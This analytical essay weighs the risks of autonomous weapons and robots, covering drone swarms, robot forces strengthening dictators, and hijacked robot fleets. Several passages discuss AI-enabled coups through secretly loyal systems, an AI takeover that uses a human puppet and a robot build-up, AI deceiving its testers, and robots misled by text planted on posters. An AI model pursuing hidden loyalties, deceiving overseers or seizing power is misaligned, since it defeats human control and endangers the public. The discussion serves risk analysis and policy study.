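The best-known dispute over the film took place in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In December 2017 it published *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) by Paul Scharre, who had helped shape the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre called the film effective as propaganda but not as an argument for a ban. He agreed that the technology existed, but said the film made four further assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full. He judged them questionable at best and "completely fanciful" at worst. Russell and co-authors (2018) replied the following month in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*.

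Scharre first disputed the idea that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction. Russell and his co-authors answered that manufacturers were already mass-producing a small armed drone, the Switchblade, and that the US Air Force had released 103 Perdix micro-drones from three fighter aircraft in a 2016 test. They expected an arms race to make such machines smaller, cheaper and more numerous. Neither example was an armed autonomous swarm, since the Switchblade needed a radio link and the Perdix drones carried no weapons. But Russell's argument does not require governments to intend the drones as weapons of mass destruction. If a government bought them to fight other armies, somebody could still use them against civilians.

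The two sides disagreed most about defences, which determine what share of the drones reach their targets. Scharre wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure and that even chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film. The reply cited the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had every reason to find a defence, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties its countermeasures were no more than 1.5 percent effective. The example shows that a strong motive does not guarantee a quick solution, but it is weak evidence about small drones, which differ from bombers in almost every respect that matters to a defender. Wire can protect a window, but many people in a city are outdoors, so the dispute is about how many people defences could protect and at what cost.

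Scharre also rejected the assumption that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, which affects how many weapons a non-state group could launch. Russell and his co-authors thought that mass-produced autonomous drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles. They cited an estimate that ISIS had a budget of $2 billion in 2015, and said this was probably enough to buy millions of the drones on a black market. But even at $1,000 each, two million drones would have used up the group's entire budget for the year, and Choussat more recently estimated that a machine able to search inside buildings would cost thousands of dollars.

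The two sides disagree less about small numbers of weapons. Scharre conceded that nothing can stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and Russell sees no obvious way to prevent it either. But Scharre thought the technology was too widespread for a ban to work, while Russell wants a treaty to prevent mass production, as he believes the Chemical Weapons Convention has done for poison gas.

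Scharre's last doubt was whether terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks. Russell and his co-authors replied that autonomy would let small groups attack on a scale that only states can otherwise achieve, and so would shift power towards groups that treaties and trade do not restrain. They called scalability an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". With autonomy, the number of available pilots would no longer limit the size of an attack, but a small group would still have to gather thousands of weapons in secret before its software was of any use, and autonomy does not ensure that it could.

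Neither side said much about the share of weapons that would hit their targets, and there is hardly any evidence on it. Kallenborn could find no case of a true swarm in combat as of 2020. The closest was in January 2018, when 13 crude drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped all of them without injuries. The group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed an expensive missile launcher, but Kallenborn found nothing to confirm this. Drones have since killed many soldiers in Ukraine, but mostly one at a time and with a pilot, so those deaths do not show what an autonomous mass attack would achieve.

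### Whether drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Russell and his co-authors called autonomous weapons "potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction", and the label matters in law. The treaties on the seabed and outer space ban states from stationing weapons of mass destruction there but do not define the term. The label can also affect decisions to go to war. Kallenborn cites a 2012 poll in which 17 percent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, but 63 percent would if its government used chemical weapons on its people.

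A United Nations commission drew up a definition in 1948. It covers nuclear explosives, weapons that use radioactive material, chemical or biological weapons that can kill, and any later invention "comparable in destructive effect" to these. Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, counted more than 40 definitions with some official or semi-official standing, most of them variations on five.

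Kallenborn finds the UN wording too loose to be useful. Chemical and biological weapons include poisons that assassins have used to kill one person, so a handgun is "comparable in destructive effect" to some of them. He asks instead why governments treat these weapons differently from conventional ones, and finds three reasons:

- They can do far more harm. Drone swarms can too, because their owner can always add more drones.
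- They raise a special moral concern, because they cannot spare civilians. Swarms share this fault only if they are armed and fully autonomous, since current software cannot reliably tell a soldier with a rifle from a farmer with a rake.
- They kill in unusual ways, such as by disease or radiation. Swarms do not, because they carry ordinary weapons.

He concludes that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction and that other swarms are not. In a shorter article for the Modern War Institute, he urged the US government to adopt this position formally and extend its export controls to armed, fully autonomous swarms.

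The moral test may not always rule out these swarms. Kallenborn cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks robots could eventually distinguish civilians from soldiers better than people do, partly because a robot is expendable and can risk holding its fire. But this improvement would not protect civilians from a government that wanted to kill them.

The test of harm is the weakest part of the case. Kallenborn argues that a large enough swarm can pass any threshold for mass destruction, but so can enough rifles. Each rifle needs a person to fire it, so his argument depends on Russell's. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn 2020) uses 1,000 armed drones as a rough baseline. If one drone in eight killed someone, that swarm would cause about 125 deaths. That would be a massacre, but a low death toll for a weapon in the same legal category as the atomic bomb.

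To count as a weapon of mass destruction under the 1948 definition, a swarm needs only to match lethal chemical weapons, not the atomic bomb. Kallenborn ranks autonomous swarms with lethal chemical weapons, some biological weapons and perhaps the smallest nuclear ones, so a very large swarm would probably qualify even under this definition, whose wording he criticises.

### Atrocity, collapse or extinction

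According to Kallenborn, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed between 90,000 and 146,000 people. An attacker whose drones caused one death for every eight launched would need roughly 700,000 to 1.2 million drones to kill as many. Drones could be more selective than a nuclear bomb and would leave no fallout, but they are far less effective at killing very large numbers of people quickly and reliably. They are more comparable to chemical weapons, which killed about 90,000 people in all of the First World War.

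A contagious disease differs from both because it multiplies in its victims and can keep spreading after the attacker has run out of material. Unless a drone can copy itself, each further death requires another weapon from a factory, and the killing stops when the supply runs out.

For the same reason, the scalability argument gives almost no reason to fear human extinction. Killing eight billion people at one death per eight drones would take 64 billion drones, and a smaller share of the drones would reach their targets as survivors scattered and hid. Russell's highest figure is millions of casualties.

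Societal collapse is harder to rule out, but the argument does not establish it. A city under prolonged attack could lose its food supply and medical care, which would cause deaths beyond those the formula counts. In the Blitz, nearly all the bombers got through and about 40,000 civilians were killed, but British society did not collapse. To bring down a whole country, an attacker would probably have to strike many cities for months while keeping its factories running and surviving retaliation. Choussat himself predicts a world of constant tension, in which even minor military powers hold swarms as deterrents.

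The argument does support the possibility of mass atrocity. A state could plausibly manufacture enough autonomous weapons to kill tens of thousands of people, and doing so would require no general intelligence or new science. Retaliation might deter some attackers, but Walsh, Russell and Tegmark warned in *Why we really should ban autonomous weapons* that cheap micro-robots could kill thousands anonymously. Kallenborn thinks instead that a massive swarm would be easy to notice and hard to deny, particularly if the defenders recovered a drone.

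A government that attacked its own population would have less reason to hide. Kallenborn fears that autonomous swarms could appeal to genocidal states, which would face neither an air force nor an organised defence. Their victims could stop few of the weapons. Such a government already has the money and the factories, but it has always also needed many people willing to do the killing.

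## The case that robot forces would strengthen dictators

Soldiers and police sometimes refuse to act against their fellow citizens. In February 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines sent armoured vehicles against mutinous officers in Manila. Civilians blocked the road, the marines did not fire on them, and Marcos fled the country two days later. Robots would have stopped for that crowd only if someone had designed them to.

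The argument that robots would help dictators has four steps:

- A ruler cannot control a country alone, so he needs soldiers and police.
- Soldiers and police can refuse orders, desert or change sides. A ruler therefore has to keep them content and avoid orders that they would not carry out.
- A robot follows any order that its software accepts. It refuses only if its designers made it able to.
- A ruler with enough robots could give orders that people would refuse, and would escape a check that has ended many regimes.

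Political scientists have evidence on how much rulers depend on soldiers. The claims about robots are still mostly forecasts.

### From knights to coups

In his TED talk *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*, the novelist Daniel Suarez (2013) based his version of the argument on the history of warfare. Around 1400, armour and castles cost so much that a few people could dominate everyone else. Gunpowder and cannon made both obsolete, and the size of an army came to matter more than the quality of its knights. As leaders relied on more of their people, they began to share power. Autonomous weapons need very few people, so Suarez feared they could reverse "a five-century trend toward democracy". The political scientist Carles Boix also holds that successive military technologies have shifted the balance of power between states and citizens.

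Suarez described automatic gun stations on the border between North and South Korea that could identify a person and open fire, one of them at more than a kilometre. A human still decided whether to shoot, but only because the operators chose to work that way. A ruler who distrusted his guards could let the guns fire without human approval.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, covers people who seize power as well as rulers who already have it. The three writers argue that a coup has always needed many helpers, and that AI could replace those helpers. They concentrate on AI systems that outperform human experts, but some of the routes to power they describe would also work with much simpler machines.

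| Route | Does it need general AI? |
|---|---|
| A head of state replaces soldiers and police with machines that obey only him | Not for guarding buildings or firing on crowds, but replacing commanders and investigators would need it |
| Someone who builds military machines gives them a secret loyalty | Not for a hidden override command, but a system that conceals its aims and waits for the right moment would need it |
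| A leader replaces civil servants with loyal AI systems | Yes |
| A small group has sole access to AI that is better than experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design | Yes |
| A group uses AI labour to design and build its own robot army | Yes, unless the group already has a large human workforce |

Davidson and his co-authors recommend designing AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. This safeguard works poorly in a robot without general intelligence, because such a robot is less able than a general AI to recognise a plot that it is part of, though it is also less able to plot against anyone itself. A soldier may realise that an order to surround parliament is illegal, but a patrol robot has only a location and a list of permitted actions. Its designers could forbid it to enter certain areas or require two officials to approve any use of force, but whoever controls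 the software could remove those limits.

### How often refusal brings down a regime

The best-known statistics on security forces refusing orders come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of these campaigns aimed to overthrow a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. The paper counts a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, and excludes ordinary desertion.

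They then estimated how defections related to the ratio between a campaign's chance of success and its chance of failure:

- Among 234 campaigns that governments met with violence, the ratio was 4.44 times as high when security forces defected.
- Among 94 nonviolent campaigns, it was 46.51 times as high.
- Among 173 violent campaigns, it was 2.10 times as high, which was not statistically significant.

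The figure of 46.51 for nonviolent campaigns is how much defections multiplied the ratio of success to failure, not the probability of success. Suppose a campaign would otherwise have one chance of success for every four of failure, which is a 20 percent chance if partial successes are left out. Multiplying the ratio by 46.51 raises that to about 92 percent. This is an enormous difference, although an estimate this large from only 94 campaigns is bound to be imprecise. E-International Relations' *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a review of the pair's later book, gives a more modest figure of a 60 percent increase in the probability of success when defections occur.

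Neither figure shows that defections cause regimes to fall. Soldiers may abandon a ruler because he is already losing, and the data do not record which happened first. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design cannot establish causality. They also could not include movements that a government crushed at the start, so their sample probably overrepresents successful ones.

Security forces defected in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and about 32 percent of the successful violent ones, so many campaigns won without defections. In many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe, civilians and officials may have withdrawn their support while the security forces did not. A robot army would not prevent civilians and officials from doing this, and the ruler would still need people to collect taxes and run the power stations, at least until full automation took away citizens'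 economic leverage.

A policy can also fail even when troops obey orders. On 12 November 1991, Indonesian soldiers fired on a peaceful funeral procession in Dili, the capital of occupied East Timor, and killed more than 200 people. A British filmmaker recorded the massacre, and the broadcast caused outrage around the world. East Timorese activists then sought allies inside Indonesia, and in 1999, a year after the dictator Suharto fell, their country voted for independence. If robots had fired on the procession, the footage would have been the same. But foreign outrage mattered partly because Indonesia's new government wanted to restore its international credibility, and it would matter less to rulers who need little from other countries.

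### The bargain between rulers and armies

Eva Bellin, in *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2004), argued that dictatorships survive when their security forces have both the capacity and the will to repress. She based this on a comparison of countries, not a statistical estimate. Money and foreign support maintain the capacity. The will depends partly on how the ruler has organised the forces. Officers who owe their posts to family or sect have more reason to repress, because they may lose everything under a new government, while professional officers can expect to keep their careers.

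The Arab uprisings of 2011 fit this account fairly well. The armies of Tunisia and Egypt declined to save their presidents, while much of Syria's army fought for its ruler. Bahrain's monarchy relied on security forces that included many foreign recruits, and called in Saudi troops. Rulers have long looked for forces with no ties to the protesters, and robots would be an extreme version of such a force. A ruler who could pay for them would not need to rely on sectarian loyalty for forces willing to repress.

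Most dictators, however, are in more danger from insiders than from crowds. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two-thirds, in coups, while popular uprisings removed 32.

Svolik explains part of this danger as a bargain between ruler and army that goes wrong. A ruler who expects mass unrest needs a strong army, but the officers of a strong army can demand money, independence and eventually a say in government. Keeping the army weak protects him from his officers but leaves him more exposed to the public. Robots could release him from this dilemma by giving him a powerful force without soldiers who could make such demands. This is a better reason to expect dictators to want robots than the fear of another Manila. It applies only if the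 ruler controls the machines himself, because a general who controlled them could remove him with fewer accomplices than past coups required.

### Whether states that need soldiers concede more

Suarez's history implies that ordinary people gained rights because rulers needed them to fight. Alesina, Reich and Riboni propose a similar theory in a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). They argue that when states began to conscript mass armies in the late 18th century, elites provided more public goods and took less for themselves so that people would accept war. Elites also tried to make their populations more alike through nation-building, so not everything they did was a concession.

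The most thorough data on mass armies come from Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*. They studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, using 443 observations from years of war. They found that railways made mass armies possible, because without trains an army of millions would have starved. In their estimates, each additional thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops. In their data, France mobilised at most 2.7 percent of its population in the revolutionary and Napoleonic wars, but more than 15 percent in the First World War.

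Later technology seems to have had the opposite effect. Great powers that had acquired cruise missiles mobilised a share of their population about 1.3 percentage points smaller, or about three points smaller after the researchers allowed for wealth, democracy and other factors. The researchers treat the missiles as a sign of a wider shift towards delivering explosives precisely from a distance. The result is fragile, since it disappears if both world wars are left out.

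Onorato and colleagues tested what determines the size of armies, not whether rulers with larger armies concede more. They found that democracies mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their people than other states, but this could be because citizens with rights are more willing to serve, rather than because service earned them rights. They also cite research linking the mass wars of the 20th century to more progressive taxes and a falling share of income for the rich, which is closer to the evidence Suarez needs.

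Their dates do not fit his account well. Gunpowder had been in use for centuries before armies numbered in the millions, and great powers began to shrink their armies around 1970, shortly before democracy spread through southern Europe, Latin America and eastern Europe. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, lists strikes and the state's reliance on a broad tax base among the other sources of citizens' leverage, and notes that there is no single accepted theory of what caused democracy.

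This record shows that democracy can survive the end of the mass army, but the smaller armies that replaced it were still made up of people. A state with a professional force of 100,000 doesn't need the average citizen as a soldier, so he can't bargain with his service, but members of that force can still refuse to shoot him. Replacing them with robots would remove that protection too, and no great power has yet tried this.

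### Replacing 100,000 people with machines

Suppose the ruler of a country of 20 million people replaces each of his 100,000 soldiers and police with a machine, and employs 5,000 technicians to maintain them, one for every 20 machines. The share of the population whose obedience he needs falls from one in 200 to one in 4,000.

Replacing soldiers with robots helps a dictator less than it seems to, because although he needs fewer people to stay loyal, fewer defectors can bring him down. If losing a third of his force would be enough, about 33,300 soldiers would have had to refuse orders, compared with about 1,700 technicians in a robot force. A conspiracy is easier to organise among 1,700 people than among 33,300.

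The ruler gains most from who the technicians are and where they work. He can fill 5,000 posts from one family network or region, or hire foreigners. Even if he spent only half the old payroll on them, each would earn ten times what a soldier did. They would also work in depots, away from the crowds, so they would not have to face a neighbour when deciding whether to obey.

A strike by technicians would also take effect slowly, whereas soldiers who refuse to shoot stop the shooting at once. If each machine needed servicing once every 30 days, with the work spread evenly over the month, and all 5,000 technicians walked out, about 77 percent of the machines would still be running a week later. The crisis in Manila lasted four days, so a technicians' strike would have taken effect too late to matter. Strikers would have far more power if the machines' batteries needed changing by hand every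 few hours.

The figure of 5,000 also excludes supervisors. If every ten machines needed one, the ruler would depend on another 10,000 people, or 15,000 in all. If chips and batteries came from abroad, a foreign government could stop the supply, though stockpiles would delay the effect. The most dangerous people to the ruler would be the few administrators able to change the software on every machine, because any one of them who changed sides might take the whole army with them.

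No ruler could make this replacement today. Police question suspects, search homes and put people in cells, and robots that struggle to load a car part in a new position cannot do that work. But a ruler might not need to replace everyone. The order soldiers are most likely to refuse is to fire on a crowd. If machines could carry it out, he could leave the rest to people who would never have to decide whether to shoot. Those people might still turn on him after a massacre, so a partial replacement would weaken the check on his power without removing it.

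### Hackers, rivals and armed citizens

A force that obeys one set of commands is vulnerable to anyone who can issue them. An intruder who reached the command system of a robot army would not need to persuade anyone, whereas mutineers in a human army have to persuade one another, unit by unit, and risk being informed on. The hostile software update that Vermeer and colleagues feared for civilian robots would also endanger a dictator's machines.

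A dictator could divide the robots among several services with separate controls, much as dictators have long used a presidential guard to counterbalance the regular army. The more he divided them, the less damage a single theft of control would do. But he would also need the loyalty of more commanders, which would restore some of the dependence he bought the robots to escape. This is a serious drawback for a ruler whose most likely enemies are insiders. Robots may well make it harder for the public to end a dictatorship but easier for one dictator to replace another.

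Citizens can buy drones too, and cheap drones have already let weaker forces destroy expensive equipment. But an armed uprising gives up much of what makes popular resistance effective. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. They argue that armed attacks unite a regime's supporters, because it is dangerous to defect to people who may kill you. A drone campaign could therefore strengthen the loyalty of the technicians and officials the opposition most needs to win over.

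Those success rates come from a century in which every security force was human. If there were no soldiers left to win over, peaceful protest would lose part of its advantage. Violence might look better by comparison, but it would not necessarily work well, because the state would normally have more drones, along with jammers and the power to control imports.

### Surveillance and robots now in use

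As Suarez himself pointed out, some dictators may never need a robot army, because they can stop opposition before protests begin. Phone locations, messages and payments reveal who knows whom, and software can pick out the organisers who hold a movement together. A government could remove these organisers early with a small number of loyal police, and would then face fewer crowds. Data on uprisings would mostly leave out the movements stopped this way, because the data cover only campaigns that grew large enough for scholars to notice.

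This weakens the claim that robots are what dictators lack, but a ruler with extensive surveillance still sometimes needs force. Protests often start without organisers, after a price rise or a death in custody, and the ruler then depends on whether people will obey his orders to suppress them. Surveillance reduces how often this happens, and armed robots would improve his chances of suppressing the protests that still occur.

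Governments have recently used robots within their own borders mostly to watch people. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iran was using drones to enforce its rules on women's headscarves. In June 2025, US Customs and Border Protection confirmed that it had flown Predator drones over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, to give officers on the ground an aerial view. In Shenzhen, a humanoid robot accompanied police on patrol in early 2025, but it mainly greeted passers-by. People still made the arrests in all three cases.

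Haiti has gone further. From March 2025, a government task force used drones carrying explosives against the gangs that controlled most of the capital. In September 2025, a strike in the Cité Soleil district killed several children. People piloted these drones and could have refused, and the targets were heavily armed gangs rather than protesters. But remote control let the pilots attack from a distance, in neighbourhoods that the police could no longer safely enter, without any need for the drones to choose their own targets.

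## The case that robots alone are not the danger

Some researchers think that robots, like the drones in Haiti, are only as dangerous as whoever or whatever directs them. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND worry most about general AI, which they fear could one day take control of millions of robots at once. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI and the machines it runs to spread slowly enough for people to adapt.

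### An attack with hijacked robots

Vermeer and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area. Self-driving vehicles block the motorways to emergency services, and autonomous locomotives block the railway. The fires, blasts and chemicals endanger the million people who live or work nearby, and the attack disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs take longer than they once would have, because robots have taken over much of the work and few people still know how to do it.

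The attackers need explosives, but they do not have to build or smuggle thousands of drones, because the victims have already bought the machines and put them in place. Building or smuggling the drones was the main obstacle for terrorists in the attacks Russell feared.

In this scenario, general AI hacks into many models of robot, coordinates them across a city, and lets each machine work out how to carry out a broad order. In their table of attackers and harms, the researchers assume throughout that the attackers have such an AI. The milder harms include a stalker sending a drone after someone, or a criminal paying a "robot hijacker for hire" to have a household robot assault its owner. The table has no catastrophic entry for individuals, so the researchers apparently do not expect one person to cause a catastrophe, even with general AI.

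They also think that existing good practice for securing machines, if properly applied, could manage the risk from most robots without general AI. A footnote limits this claim to civilian robots by excluding machines that an enemy state builds for war.

### Robots as a necessary part of an AI takeover

Robots are also secondary in some accounts of how AI could destroy humanity. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, argues that an AI could kill everyone without robots, but would then lose the people who keep its power stations running. The AI could also rule without robots by forcing people to work for it. It would need robots only to outlast humanity, and they would have to replace every worker it depended on.

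In the essay's scenario, an AI takes power in one country through a human puppet, has robots build more robots there, and then attacks the rest of the world with diseases, nuclear weapons and drone swarms. The robot economy would have to grow to a size comparable with the world economy. This growth would be an industrial explosion, in which machines build the factories that make more machines. The essay guesses that it might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, but gives no calculation. The essay concedes that the build-up would be hard to hide and that other countries could attack before it was finished.

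The AI causes this catastrophe, using robots, but robots still matter for prevention. If an AI cannot survive without a robot workforce, a government that doubts it can control the AI could limit the workforce instead.

### What it would cost to limit robots

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their proposed safeguards in a pyramid. The base is safe design, which makes a broken robot move out of the way and stop. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is law, including liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and bans on the most dangerous combinations of abilities.

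The levels share a principle from computer security, that a machine should have no more ability than its job requires. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hijacked humanoid. The researchers suggest that robots might use only specialised software while moving about, and receive updates only when plugged into an authorised charging station. They also suggest keeping robots out of military command centres.

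A humanoid robot is worth buying because it can move around, handle objects and run powerful software, and an attacker would want it for the same reasons. The researchers therefore conclude that few restrictions, if any, would reduce the danger in every setting without an economic cost. They reasoned about the machines and did not estimate the cost, so their conclusion does not show that the restrictions would be too expensive. They also suggest banning weapons on civilian robots, which would cost most owners nothing.

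Some safeguards also work against each other. The proposals would forbid most wireless connections to keep hijackers out, but would require an encrypted link through which authorised people could take over an out-of-control robot. An attacker would try to break into that link. Alt and colleagues point out that without the link, shutting down a fleet might mean sending people to warehouses, hospitals and private homes.

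Even good security may not stop an attacker from misdirecting a robot built on a general-purpose model. Alt and colleagues cite trials in which researchers misled real robots with text on posters and bags. The robots read the text as instructions, so the researchers didn't have to break into their software. Connecting a robot to a more general model can therefore create a new weakness long before that model has general intelligence.

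### Robots as ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, persuading people to use it, and rebuilding organisations around it. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the invention stage.

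DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned in a few hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars are robots that improve through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it has taken them more than two decades. AlphaZero could lose games without hurting anyone, whereas a car crash can kill someone, so developers could increase the amount of real driving only gradually.

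Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what a system can do and what it can do dependably. In February 2026, they and Stephan Rabanser proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). A robot that succeeds on average may still fail in ways its owner cannot predict. Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026) gives one reason, reporting a test in which AI models struggled to estimate the size, speed and distance of objects in videos.

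Even reliable machines take time to raise productivity. Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came once owners had redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Humanoids that work only in spaces prepared for them may need similar changes, although companies designed them to fit into buildings made for people partly to avoid such changes.

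Law and competition can also punish careless companies. Waymo developed self-driving cars cautiously and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause these failures. Three companies are too few to establish a rule, and the result depended on crashes being easy to trace to the company responsible. Their essay contrasts cars with social media, where harm is hard to attribute and regulators have been slow to act.

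The essay also considers a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and misunderstands the order, so it breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and send it for redesign long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a machine has to behave well in small matters before people give it larger ones. They therefore regard a catastrophe caused by misunderstood orders as speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is.

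This argument is persuasive about robots that are clumsy or too literal, since their faults show up early, but less so about robots with a hidden command. A police robot with a secret override could run thousands of errands perfectly before anyone used the override. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI systems that deceive their testers, and treat the problem as one that engineers can solve, partly by examining the system's internals. A buyer can examine a robot's internals only if the manufacturer allows it.

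In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor corrected readers who took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. They also explained that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept that robots will spread slowly and still doubt that people will keep them under control. Their original essay lists mass surveillance, concentration of power and support for authoritarian rule among the risks that matter more if AI is normal technology. A reader can therefore share their view and still fear that robots would strengthen dictators.

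### Where slow adoption offers little protection

The capability-reliability gap protects people when whoever uses a machine suffers serious consequences if it fails. For example, a carmaker may lose its licence if its cars crash. The gap does little to prevent the indiscriminate attacks that Russell feared, because an attacker whose drone misses loses only the drone.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on resilience, which is how well society can withstand and recover from attacks. They set this out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) by the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them that AI would change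 the labour market slowly, but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action.

They prefer resilience to restricting access because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that made controls on nuclear weapons at least partly enforceable. They think restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous AI abilities by a few months at most. This argument is weaker for robots than for software, because motors and batteries cannot be downloaded and a robot fleet needs factories, supply chains and maintenance. Governments therefore have more ways to restrict robots than the programs that run them, although parts that are already cheap and widely sold would be hard to control.

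The 2025 essay also excludes military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. According to an article in Lawfare, AI is not spreading through armed forces the way it spreads through business. On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon labelled the AI company Anthropic a national security risk because of its limits on military use of its technology. Less than 24 hours later, the US military reportedly used Anthropic's language model, Claude, in launching its operations in Iran.

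Some evidence suggests that armies adopt robots slowly. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Armies can adopt language models faster than drones because staff can use the models on computers they already have, whereas drones require purchases, training and maintenance. A country at war may accept risks that a peacetime army would not. Ukraine's use of drones shows how quickly an army can adopt robots when fighting for survival, though researchers disagree about how far drones have changed warfare.

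### People can supply the planning

Accounts of AI takeover usually require a single system that is very good at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or weapons design, and that also makes plans and understands how gaining power would help it carry them out. The main reply to the view that robots alone are not the danger is that one system need not have all these abilities, because people can make the plans and use a machine that has the skill.

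Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges in the late 2000s, had no aims and did not understand what it was for. People chose the target, gathered intelligence and spent years preparing the attack. Robots can likewise be useful to a hostile government or a ruler planning a coup without having aims or understanding what they are used for.

The paperclip errand screens out robots that disobey or misunderstand instructions, but it would not reveal this danger, because an obedient robot passes even if it will later carry out a criminal order. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing cannot make an AI model impossible to misuse, because the model often lacks information about a task's purpose. They would rely mainly on other defences, such as hardening the infrastructure that attackers target.

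Human planning also has limits, because people can attend to only a few things at once. Suppose attackers hijack 10,000 humanoids that cannot manage an unfamiliar task alone. A general AI could replace all the human operators, but without one the attackers would need 10,000 people if each robot requires its own operator, or 500 if one person could supervise 20 robots. Even a conspiracy of 500 would leave a trail of messages and payments, and some members might inform on the others.

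Ten thousand hijacked cars would require far less supervision. One person could order them all to stop, which in a busy city would block ambulances and fire engines. So attackers could carry out the part of the port scenario that involves jamming the motorways without general AI, but getting thousands of robots to collect explosives, load them and carry them past guards would take much more judgement on the spot.

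Purpose-built weapons largely avoid this limit because killing whoever is in an area takes little judgement. So the reply is most convincing for the robots that both RAND's paper and the 2025 essay exclude.

### The flaw in Unitree's robots

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in two four-legged models and two humanoid models (the G1 and H1) made by the Chinese firm Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), an attacker within wireless range could take complete control of a robot. Makris and Finisterre said that a compromised robot could then find and take over others nearby without further human help. The magazine knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

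The public evidence was more modest than the claim, because the demonstration that Makris and Finisterre published only restarted a robot. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* pointed out that any real spread would depend on how owners had set up and used their robots and whether they had installed fixes.

The two researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and they told IEEE Spectrum that the company stopped replying in July. PC Gamer reported that they complained of "no meaningful engagement" with the problem. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users soon. Makris was also worried that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing one of the affected models, and he said they had ignored his attempt to warn them.

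A year later, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reported that another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, had found a new way to take over the G1 remotely and use it to attack other robots. He tested this on only two robots in the same room. Among other things, an attacker could switch off collision detection on the G1, which weighs about 40 kilograms. Unitree responded better this time. It fixed the problem in its online service within about two months and paid a $5,000 reward, but the weaknesses in the robot's own software will take longer to repair.

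In one respect, these cases weaken RAND's argument that the danger depends on general AI. A few people found ways to take over robots, and apparently to make the takeover spread, without general AI. Better AI might find such flaws faster and in more robot models, but mass hijacking does not require it.

A takeover that passes only between neighbouring robots is still hard to turn into a mass attack. Its reach depends on how many other vulnerable robots each compromised robot can infect. If the average is 0.5, one takeover leads to an average of two compromised robots, including the first. If it is 0.9, the total averages ten. Above one, the takeover can keep spreading until no vulnerable robots remain nearby. That might happen in a crowded warehouse, but not in a laboratory with only one robot.

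An attacker who controlled a manufacturer's software updates would not face this limit, because one update can reach robots in every city. Manufacturers need the same update system to repair flaws quickly, so removing it would create a different danger. A government might not have to hack the system if it could order the manufacturer to send a hostile update. Vermeer and colleagues fear that China could use robots sold by Chinese firms for spying and sabotage in the United States. General AI would make those robots far more useful to an attacker, but even without general AI, a government could disable a fleet or cause widespread crashes.

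## Whether machines can reproduce without general intelligence

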